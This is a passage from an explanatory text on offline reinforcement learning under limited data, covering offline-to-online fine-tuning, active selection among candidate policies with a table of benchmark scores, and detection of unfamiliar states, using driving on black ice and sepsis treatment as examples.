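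Even an active filter depends on the accuracy of its model. On black ice, braking slows a car less than the model predicts, so a command the filter approved can still end in a collision. In sepsis treatment, a designer would have to specify which combinations of blood pressure, fluid and drugs are safe for a particular patient, and doctors disagree about that.

### Learning from new experience

The most direct remedy for missing data is to collect it. In offline-to-online fine-tuning, a policy trained on logged data acts in the environment, and the learner updates it using the results. This requires a reward instead of the demonstrator that DAgger uses to label new states.

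Performance can fall when online training begins. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this drop as a major difficulty and adds that the caution needed for offline training can slow later progress. Pessimistic value estimates plausibly cause some of these drops. Suppose the offline stage rated braking at −20 when its true value is 5, and a first trial of swerving returns −2. Swerving now looks better than braking, so the policy switches to it and performs worse until new experience corrects the estimate for braking.

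In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) study which policy to fine-tune when trials are limited. They trained 16 candidates on each log, using four algorithms with four settings each, and allowed a million new steps in total. Each round used 4,000 steps to train one candidate and 1,000 to test it, which left 200 rounds to divide among the candidates.

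After each round, the method fits a straight line to the candidate's recent scores and extrapolates it, with a margin for uncertainty. It then picks the candidate whose forecast is the fewest margins below the best score so far. If that score is 60, a steady candidate with a forecast of 55 and a margin of 2 is 2.5 margins below it. An erratic candidate with a forecast of 40 and a margin of 10 is only 2 margins below it, so it gets the next round.

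The table gives average scores over 23 simulated datasets. Zero is the score of random actions, and 100 is the best score possible with perfect foresight and the same candidates and budget.

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random candidate, no fine-tuning | 16.3 |
| Best candidate, no fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| Budget split equally | 63.1 |
| Whole budget on one random candidate | 64.3 |
| Active choice | 82.3 |

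The first two rows show how badly offline policies can do in these tests. In the maze tasks, the average candidate scored −13.3, worse than random actions. Each test used a fixed starting state, so the scores do not measure performance across all starting states.

Active choice had the highest average in every group of tasks, but it scored only 53.6 on a four-legged robot and 64.6 on a swimming one. In those tasks the candidates improved little for a long time, so the forecasts had no trend to extrapolate. Unlike this version of the method, an earlier one in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used off-policy estimates to decide which candidates to try first. The estimates were often inaccurate but tended to rank the candidates usefully.

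The budget is only a limit on the number of steps, whatever happens during them. At ten decisions per second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving, and a step that ends in a crash uses no more of the budget than any other. The final score also counts only the best policy found along the way, so a severe drop in performance during fine-tuning does not lower it. Leaving out such drops is reasonable in a simulator, but on a road or a hospital ward they may be the main objection to the approach.

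Ni and colleagues argue for policies that can adapt before anyone retrains them. Such a policy takes the recent history as input as well as the current state, so if the car slid at the last bend, it can brake earlier for the next one without any change to its parameters. They want offline training to retain several explanations of the data, such as a dry road and a slippery one, and to teach the policy how to act under each. Their position paper does not test how well this training works. The policy also cannot adapt if its first slide ends in a crash.

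### Recognising an unfamiliar state

SPIBB, Lyapunov density models and any system that hands control to a person all need a measure of how familiar a state is. In a small grid, the learner can count visits, but with continuous states the measure has to reflect which differences between states matter.

In a helicopter simulation, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with estimates based on distance. Each logged example of the same action added 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if it was more than one unit away. With logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB beat the baseline on average at thresholds of 1 or more, and in the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. They chose this task because straight-line distance between its states is meaningful. Straight-line distance is often not meaningful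 between camera images, because a shadow across the road changes far more pixels than a child at the kerb.

Learned detectors are meant to give a better measure. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains one diffusion model to reconstruct logged actions from noisy versions and another to do the same for logged states. It uses the two models to detect unfamiliar actions and then sort those actions, so that training does not have to penalise them all equally. Another common signal is disagreement among several networks, but experiments by Rudner and colleagues showed that the networks can agree confidently far from the demonstrations.

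Even a good detector can raise too many alarms. Suppose one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar ones. Only about 9% of its alarms are then real. At ten decisions per second, a false alarm comes roughly every ten seconds, which is far too often to call for a human driver. A system that falls back on a tested baseline instead can tolerate more false alarms, because each one is less disruptive.

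Familiarity is also an imperfect sign of safety. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model can still be wrong inside the region its data cover. And a detector can use only what the sensors measure. Black ice can look just like a wet road, and the log may contain thousands of examples of wet roads, so the state appears familiar until the car fails to slow down.
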